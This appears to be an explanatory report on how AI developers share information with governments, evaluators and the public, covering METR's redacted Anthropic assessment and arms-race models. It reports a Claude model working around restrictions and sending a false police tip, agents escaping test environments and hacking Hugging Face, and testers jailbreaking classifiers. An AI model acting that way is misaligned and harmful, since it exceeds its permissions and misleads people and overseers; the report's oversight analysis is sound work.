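# Sharing information for international AI governance: mechanisms and safeguards

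## What information AI oversight needs and who holds it

In information sharing for AI governance, companies that build advanced AI models pass facts about them to governments, international bodies and researchers who want to judge whether the models are safe. Most of these facts concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Training one takes data, computing power and staff worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, so very few organisations do it. These developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in their own tests. Outsiders see what developers choose to publish and what the law requires them to disclose.

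An overseer needs to know what a model can do, who uses it and for what, what is meant to stop it from doing harm and whether that works, and what has gone wrong so far. This information comes from different records, which are created at different points in a model's life and are not always held by the same party.

### The parties

- Developers train the models and hold nearly all of the original records. Most are private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.
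- Home governments are those of the countries where the developers have their headquarters. They can bind the companies directly. American states do so too: SB 53, a Californian law of 2025 on frontier models, obliges large developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
- AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The British and American institutes have the closest contact with the leading companies, and both joined an international network of such bodies. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that a company that loses trust in an institute may simply stop telling it things where no law compels it to.
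- Other governments buy, regulate or merely live with models from abroad. The European Union has gone furthest in giving itself powers over them: the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, lays down how the Commission tests models itself and how developers must give it access.
- International bodies collect and compare. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), 40 scientists working under a mandate from the UN General Assembly, assesses the evidence on capabilities and risks. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs a framework through which developers report on how they manage risk. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead of one world agency, and a patchwork is what exists.
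- Outside researchers and evaluators include university groups and non-profits such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. They work from public material or from whatever access a developer grants.
- The public includes the more than one billion people who use conversational AI every week, and everyone else whom that use affects.

### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company in California starts training a model in January, gives its own engineers access to it in June and starts selling access in September.

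In the first months, the company knows how much computing power the training run uses, what data goes into it and which training methods it uses. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider sees the size of the order and the running time, but probably little of what the chips compute. The run produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A run can take place without outsiders knowing about it, and companies say little about it afterwards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found training data and training compute among the most opaque subjects. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies in the index, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Independent researchers cannot fill the gap by repeating the run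 because they cannot afford to.

Next the company runs its evaluations, structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves, and in June internal use begins. Outsiders know least about this stage. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, looked at models that do privileged work inside a company, such as writing code for the next model, generating its training data or testing it. They drew up a list of what a developer could report about such a model:

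- on capabilities, its scores on a few public benchmarks, its relation to the company's public models, and the share of the company's internal computing that it takes up;
- on usage, the tasks it does, whether it typically runs without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- on safeguards, how staff monitor the model and whether they have tried to make it fool the monitors;
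- on governance, which uses the company forbids, roughly how many employees have access, and what happens when someone reports a problem.

Developers can answer all of these questions, or could with some bookkeeping, but governments generally cannot. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) attributes this difference to timing, since most legal duties begin when a company releases a model to customers, and outsiders have nothing to examine while a model stays inside the company. Companies do publish some facts voluntarily. Anthropic, for instance, reported that its staff widely used its Mythos Preview model during the later stages of development and estimated an average fourfold gain in their own productivity. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes making disclosure routine by having developers give selected government bodies a model card (a document describing a model's abilities,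 tests and limits) before internal use starts.

In the weeks before September, the company may give an AI safety institute or an outside evaluator access to its systems, and this access can be extensive. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Charnock and colleagues report that government testers found several ways past the filters, including universal jailbreaks, and that the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. For a while, then, the institutes knew of weaknesses unknown to customers and other governments.

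Once the model is released, knowledge of its behaviour spreads because anyone with an account can probe it. Release also generates records of what customers ask and what the model answers, which only the company holds. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that developers have no common standard for analysing such records without exposing individual users. Even the company has only a partial view, because its model may run inside the software of a hospital or a bank, where the people who see the consequences have no particular reason to report them to the company. If the company had published the weights instead of selling access, everyone could inspect the model itself, but nobody, including the developer, could follow what people did with it.

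Security breaches and incidents can produce relevant information at any stage. The company's own staff usually learn of a security breach first, if they notice it at all. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes its intended limits. Incidents can happen before release, and AI agents have already escaped their test environments. An incident that could have caused serious harm but did not is called a near miss, and there may be no victim or outside witness to report it.

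### Four reasons for secrecy

Some of these items are trade secrets that could save a competitor months. Some affect national security because a rival state could use them to catch up or find weak points. Others contain personal data, especially records of users' conversations. Still others could help criminals or anyone else who wants to steal a model or use it to cause harm. Most items in the life of the imagined model fall into more than one of these four categories.

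| Item | Trade secret | National security | Personal privacy | Useful to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | yes | yes | no | hardly |
| Training data | yes | sometimes | yes | sometimes |
| Training methods | yes | yes | no | sometimes |
| Model weights | yes | yes | sometimes | yes |
| Evaluation results before release | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Details of safeguards | yes | sometimes | no | yes |
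| Usage records | yes | sometimes | yes | sometimes |
| Reports of security breaches | sometimes | yes | sometimes | yes |

Model weights are the clearest example of sensitive information. A competitor who obtained them would avoid the cost of training, a rival state could close much of the gap with the leading companies, and a criminal could remove the safeguards. Weights also raise privacy concerns, since a model can sometimes reproduce personal details from its training data. The risk from evaluation results is less obvious. Thurnherr points out that a leaked result can direct a malicious group towards a line of work it would not have thought promising. Test methods carry a similar risk, because testers have to coax a model into trying to help with a weapon to find out whether it could, and other people can use the same techniques.

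The sensitivity of information also depends on how detailed and how old it is. According to Charnock and colleagues, a developer can usually describe its general methods for shaping a model's behaviour without revealing any particular weakness, but describing the exact layout of its monitoring would reveal one. They also suggest that a developer tell regulators immediately which model family an internal system belongs to, and tell the public after a short delay. Similarly, Thurnherr would by default withhold pre-release test results from the international network until the model is released, then decide case by case whether to share them.

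The law allows or requires information to be withheld for much the same reasons. Under California's SB 53, as ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises it, developers may redact their published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, national security, classified information, and the integrity of inspections and legal proceedings. SB 53 does not list reputational damage as a ground for redaction, although Charnock and colleagues count it among developers' reasons for reluctance to share information. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer redacted something for a permitted reason or to protect its reputation, because they cannot see the missing text.

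Who can receive confidential information depends on why it is confidential. Trade secrets must be kept from competitors, but a regulator with a duty of secrecy can see them. If the information affects national security, a foreign regulator may be the wrong recipient, however discreet it is. Sharing only totals and averages often protects privacy. If the concern is that attackers could obtain the information, every additional copy adds risk, even when a trusted recipient holds it.

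### Disclosure, confidential sharing and verification

Disclosure means making information public. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model. The report must state the model's intended uses, among other things, and large developers must also include the results of catastrophic risk assessments. Anyone can read the report and later cite it against the company.

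Confidential sharing gives information to named recipients and limits what they may do with it. The same law, for example, requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of frontier models. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, amendments removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries to the state confidential.

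Neither route shows that the information is right. That requires verification, in which someone other than the developer checks that a statement is true and complete. Charnock and colleagues give an example from 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to the strongest models they were using internally. METR could examine the models instead of relying only on the companies' descriptions, and it produced the first assessment of the risks of internal use across several companies.

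The more likely developers are to mislead, the more verification matters. Charnock and colleagues concede that a report on internal models is difficult to confirm without access, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record can be used against them later. This argument is strongest for claims that events will eventually prove true or false. If a company understates what an internal model can do, the understatement may never be discovered, or may be discovered only after serious harm, so a written record probably deters this kind of misreporting least.

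Different oversight tasks call for different ways of sharing information. Disclosure suits public debate and comparison between companies. It also helps governments as customers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that an agency buying AI needs information about the model to do its due diligence. Warnings about an unrepaired flaw must be sent quickly and confidentially, because publishing them would alert attackers before users received the fix. Confidential reports also suit regular tracking of internal models, perhaps with a public summary. Verification is necessary when a decision depends on information from a party with a stake in the outcome, such as a regulator's decision to fine a company or restrict a model. An agreement between rival states to limit what they build would need verification most, since neither would trust the other's claims.

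### Why the matter is international

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. People use the models nearly everywhere, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harm may occur outside the country where a developer built the system. The government of the affected country usually cannot examine the model for itself. According to the panel, most states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit, and even in advanced economies most governments lack the necessary technical staff.

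They are also the last to receive information. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to be open with the public and to share more detail with trusted actors, but the only governments the text names among those actors are the developers' own. California's incident rules also leave out foreign governments. When a developer reports a critical safety incident, the state may pass the report to its legislature and governor, other state agencies and the federal government, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The European Union has its own channel. Its code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, as Charnock and colleagues note. A health ministry in Nairobi whose hospitals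 run on the imagined company's model would probably depend on Washington, Brussels or the company choosing to tell it.

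## How withheld information weakens oversight

Missing information can weaken oversight in at least five ways. Overseers may not know what to ask for, may see only what the developer selects, may be unable to publish the evidence they see, may learn of a problem too late, or may be unable to compare one developer with another. Most of the cases below concern Anthropic, partly because it gave outsiders access and let them report where it had withheld something. Companies that give outsiders no access leave little record of what they withhold.

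### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, both in tests and in the company's own work. US government agencies ran some of the sites. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One of the cases began in July:

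- In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. The police had the message but no reason to suspect that a model had written it, and Anthropic had not yet noticed what its model had done.
- About two months passed before Anthropic detected the tip and reported it.
- On 9 October, Anthropic published its findings. It called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.
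- The police then complained publicly. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

For those two months the police could not have asked Anthropic about the tip, because they did not know it had any connection to the company. Each had only part of the evidence. A duty to report quickly would have shortened only the delay after Anthropic noticed the tip, and how soon it noticed depended on how well it monitored its own models. The tip did no known harm, but the police still would not have known its origin if a detective had acted on it.

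In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate, in a letter dated 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The committee could ask about this breach because it had become public, and Onwurah herself called it "widely reported", but it could not do the same for incidents known only inside a company.

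### What METR saw at Anthropic and what it could publish

An overseer with good access may still be unable to pass on what it learns. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the evaluator METR studied how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. If models help to build their successors, capabilities may advance faster than outsiders can assess them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

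Anthropic offered a great deal of internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which includes:

- measurements from pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of data) and from reinforcement learning (a later stage, in which it learns from scored attempts at tasks);
- the computing power that went into each kind of training;
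- benchmark scores for internal models;
- the company's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work;
- forecasts of how a future model would perform.

The company could still decline individual requests. The access nonetheless exceeded METR's expectations, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The team was not unanimous about the doubling.

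Readers could follow one part of the evidence fairly closely. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that the interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index alone is therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the earlier rate.

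METR's confidence in the doubling rested partly on other evidence, much of which Anthropic withheld. The study's terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and allowed METR to disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic let METR state its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might help competitors speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

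Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI caused most of the continuing acceleration, so readers could not check that conclusion. Cotra works at METR, but she had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted text, so she could not check it either.

Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers also could not check what might slow the acceleration. Cotra's calculation gives an idea of how much depends on these bottlenecks. Capabilities improve through more computing power and better methods. If they improve twice as fast while computing power grows at its old rate, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, and she uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments.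 If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of the gain in methods, or roughly four to nine times. She raises the figure to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a similar gain in their own work, about twelvefold, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra simplifies by weighting labour and experiments equally. If experiments matter more than she assumes, even very fast researchers will spend their time waiting for computing power, and the acceleration may level off. Internal data on what limits research at Anthropic could help to test this, but the public did not get that kind of data.

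Because of the redactions, other specialists had to rely on the judgement of one small team. Full publication would have let them propose better interpretations of the evidence or find mistakes, though it would not have settled everything. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

### When the developer chooses the evidence

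The same study revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR had access to a private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "about two" would have been a more informative description for the public.

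The difference between "less than two" and "about two" matters because of Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the company meets the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

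Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since its best guess was below two. The public version omitted how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

The delay also weakened oversight. Nearly four months passed between the models of 15 July and METR's review on 5 November. If progress was running at twice its historical rate, those months brought as much improvement as more than seven months used to. Brinsa argues that oversight either happens or fails to happen in the time between an internal advance and its disclosure. A reporting schedule that was adequate in 2024 may therefore be too slow now, even if companies keep to it.

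Selective disclosure was also a problem in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence that Anthropic only summarized, including a survey of how its staff used the models. In its May review, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey results weak evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Some of these problems were failures of analysis that full publication would not have fixed. But readers who see only a survey's results cannot find such faults, so releasing only summaries can conceal poor reasoning as well as trade secrets.

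Outside evaluations are open to the same influence. When METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this, so readers could discount the result, but a government that saw only the words "independent evaluation" might think the evidence was stronger than it was.

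Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out a partial remedy in October. The company acknowledged that it could not publish everything relevant to safety and had therefore begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, to close the gap between its understanding and the evaluators'. Such access makes it harder for a developer to steer an evaluator by choosing the evidence, but it does not settle how much the evaluator may publish, which was the main difficulty in the November assessment.

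### Comparing developers

An overseer also needs comparable information from other companies to tell whether one company's figures are unusual. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis of the capabilities index, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Studying the other companies in equal depth would help to decide between these explanations.

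The Foundation Model Transparency Index by Wan and colleagues, now in its third edition (2025), is the broadest comparison of AI companies' openness. Its 100 indicators cover how a company builds its model, what the model is like and what happens after release. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The researchers asked companies for the information and searched public material when a company did not supply it. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle.

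Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages do not measure exactly the same thing. The index also measures only what companies disclose, not whether the disclosures are true or the models are safe. Two developers could each earn a point for publishing test results even if they ran different tests under different conditions and nobody could tell which model was more dangerous. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence that a frontier company could do the same, because a frontier company has more to lose from telling rivals how it trains its models.

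### Governments with no developer at home

These problems are worse for a government with no authority over the company. Britain is better placed than most. In a written answer of 3 December 2026 (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), a Foreign Office minister confirmed that the country's AI Security Institute has strong relationships with frontier developers, including Anthropic, and tests the most capable models before their release.

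British legislators had no such access. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR assessment and the basis for the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

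Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that a committee could still see it in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His argument is the stronger one here, because a few named legislators are not Anthropic's competitors, although one of them could leak the document.

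The US Congress has more power than a foreign parliament to obtain withheld information, since it can compel a company based in the United States to produce documents. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. A foreign parliament can question the company's local office and complain in public, but it has little power over records kept in California.

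Most governments have no equivalent of Britain's institute and cannot subpoena the company. The European Union can make access to information a condition of selling in its market. If a small country tried this, the developer might withdraw, and local hospitals and firms would lose a tool they rely on. Such a government has to use published summaries to decide whether to allow a model into public services. METR's table of redactions at least shows it where one such document has gaps, whereas with an ordinary company report it often cannot tell that anything is missing.

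### Whether more data would help

More information might not help these governments much. The UN's scientific panel found that most of them lack technical staff, and there is far too much raw material for them to read. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A person reading one transcript a minute during working hours would need about four thousand years to finish. If METR and Anthropic's own researchers struggled to interpret the internal data on acceleration, a ministry with two engineers would hardly do better.

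This is a good argument against handing over everything, but a much weaker one against sharing particular facts that somebody has already worked out. The Philadelphia police didn't need machine learning expertise to understand that a model had sent them a false tip. Anyone who had read in August that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought a higher figure plausible, would have understood that the company was close to its own threshold.

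Harder questions need specialists, but perhaps not many. METR's assessment took two and a half people about eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Many governments could staff a study of that size if they can find the right people, though the figure excludes the years METR spent building its expertise and the time Anthropic's staff spent on the study. Governments can also get help from outside specialists. METR already gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing general-purpose models, and several small countries could share one team.

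Specialist staff are not much use without access to the evidence. Cotra has the training to analyse Anthropic's acceleration, but she had to fill gaps with assumptions because she couldn't see the unredacted evidence. A government that hired ten people like her and gave them only public documents would still be relying on guesses, though better ones. A country that can't get either specialists or access would probably benefit most from a short warning from someone who has both, with a note of what the sender had to leave out.

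## Why states and developers hold information back

Anthropic would not release METR's unredacted evidence because it could have helped competitors. States similarly worry that arms inspectors may discover their weak points while checking compliance. Researchers have used formal models of arms inspections and technology races to suggest when secrecy is justified and when it adds to the danger.

### How much an inspector can safely see

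States seldom agree to limit their arms, although both sides would save money by doing so. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. In its model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. The first state can refuse inspectors, which leaves the second with only its spies and satellites, or admit them, which makes the second more likely to notice a secret build-up. If the second state catches the first cheating, the deal ends and the two return to an arms race or go to war.

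A deal has to meet two conditions:

- Cheating must not pay. The first state compares what a successful build-up would gain with what it would lose if the other side found out. The faster it could arm and the more it would gain, the higher the chance of detection has to be.
- Inspections must not reveal so much that the second state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by arming against the weaknesses it has seen.

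An arms control deal can hold only if there is a level of openness high enough to deter cheating but low enough not to endanger either side's security. If openness carried no military risk, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could agree to perfect monitoring. Neither would then be worse off militarily than without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming.

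Suppose two rival states agree not to train AI models above a certain size, and one lets the other's inspectors into its data centres. To use invented numbers, the host would gain 60 points from an undetected forbidden training run and lose 40 if the inspectors caught it. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings an average of 60(1 − p) − 40p, or 60 − 100p, so the host can expect no gain from cheating once p reaches 60%.

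The inspectors also learn about the host's chips, security and training methods, and they learn more as their access improves. Suppose exploiting this knowledge is worth 80p to the inspecting state, and keeping the deal is worth 40. The inspecting state then has no reason to break the deal if p is at most 50%. But deterrence requires p to be at least 60%, so no deal is possible.

Now the two states replace some of the inspectors with a device that reports only whether a training run exceeded the limit. The inspecting state learns less at any given chance of detection, so exploiting what it learns is worth only 50p. The maximum rises to 80%, and any chance of detection between 60% and 80% makes a deal possible.

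| Chance of detection | Host's average gain from cheating | Inspecting state's gain from breaking the deal, without the device | The same, with the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| 60% | 0 | 48 | 30 |
| 80% | −20 | 64 | 40 |
| 90% | −30 | 72 | 45 |

A looser limit could also make the deal workable. If a forbidden run would gain the host only 30 points, because the permitted models were already nearly as good, cheating would stop being worthwhile at about 43%, and the states would not need the device. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating changes the balance of power less.

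### Iraq, battleships and missile factories

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, the office that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were big enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting either would have helped the United States, which was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took this obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating when a state has other secrets in the same place.

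Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Spies could count battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspections. Britain opposed inspections because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

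In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. Its negotiators later devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The sensor helped make the 1987 treaty possible. Negotiators can also agree to managed access, which lets a host shield sensitive items during a visit. Researchers are working on technical methods for checking data centres without revealing sensitive details.

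A large AI data centre is hard to hide, but determining how its owner uses it is much harder, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Checking that use could also expose secrets, because model weights, code and users' data may all be on the same machines. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that even inspectors who came only to count computing power could learn about weaknesses in the hardware and the types of security system installed.

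Private companies can also have reasons to withhold information. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared it would expose their trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring costs little compared with an arms race, which probably holds for AI too. They also assume that each side knows what the other stands to gain, which is doubtful when even developers disagree about what the next model will do. Finally, they assume that a successful build-up becomes known immediately because the newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. This assumption fits AI worst, since a state with a much stronger AI model could use it quietly for research. Cheating would then be more attractive than in their theory,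 and deterring it would take closer monitoring.

The trade-off also cannot explain every failure to agree. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) starts with why adversaries negotiate at all. Two governments that each expect to win an AI race may not want limits, even if inspectors would protect their secrets.

### A race in which knowledge adds to the danger

In arms control, knowing what the other side is doing makes restraint possible. In a race for a new technology, it can make both sides reckless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

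- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
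- Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose two teams are competing, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety, because taking fewer precautions raises their chance of winning too little to justify the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level of s = c/2, so weaker teams take more risk. If capabilities are public, the leader can choose a safety level only as high as its lead over the other team, up to the maximum of 1. If it chose a level higher than its lead, it could lose to a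 rival that took no precautions.

Openness about capabilities makes a race more dangerous when the teams are close and safer when one team is far ahead. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and its rival's is 1.3. If both figures are public, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If each team knows only its own figure, the leader chooses 0.75 and the chance is 25%. If the rival's capability is instead 0.3, a leader who knows this can take every precaution, and the risk disappears, while a leader who doesn't know it still runs a 25% risk.

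Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas support only in some cases their conclusion that danger grows as teams learn more about each other and themselves. When two teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more than skill, publishing capabilities lowers the risk from 78% to 67%. With five hostile teams, publishing capabilities makes almost no difference, and the number of competitors matters far more than what they know.

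### When openness makes a race safer

The highest score always wins in this model, so even a tiny lead decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

They call m the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its lead. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

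With µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. At low m, luck matters a great deal, so even states that know they are evenly matched gain little by cutting corners and mostly don't. States that know they are far behind also have little reason to gamble. Under private knowledge, a weak state may gamble because its rival could be just as weak. When states did not know even their own capabilities, the outcome was always at least as safe as under private knowledge.

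Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example of these effects. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and knew that the Soviet Union had only 4. Reliable information might have prevented a dangerous build-up. But the United States still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance cannot have been the only cause.

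The launch of Sputnik had the opposite effect. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union showed publicly that it was slightly ahead. The United States launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases show how the model might apply, but they do not test it, because other explanations also fit. The missile case also shows that making an unverified claim can be worse than saying nothing.

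### How well the race models fit AI

Some of the assumptions fit AI well. A few strong competitors are closely matched, the American and Chinese governments regard each other as rivals, and a disaster could harm people everywhere. Safety work can also delay a release. Baker and colleagues cite reports that AI companies rushed products out or fell short of commitments to invest in safety.

Other assumptions fit less well:

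- Both models have a single finishing line. AI companies release one model after another, and a company that comes second still sells its model.
- Capability is fixed, so learning about a rival changes only how much risk a team takes. In AI, news that a method works can help rivals to copy it.
- Safety always costs performance. A model that follows instructions more reliably may be both safer and more useful.
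- The teams cannot make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave this to future work, although agreements are a main reason for sharing information in the first place.

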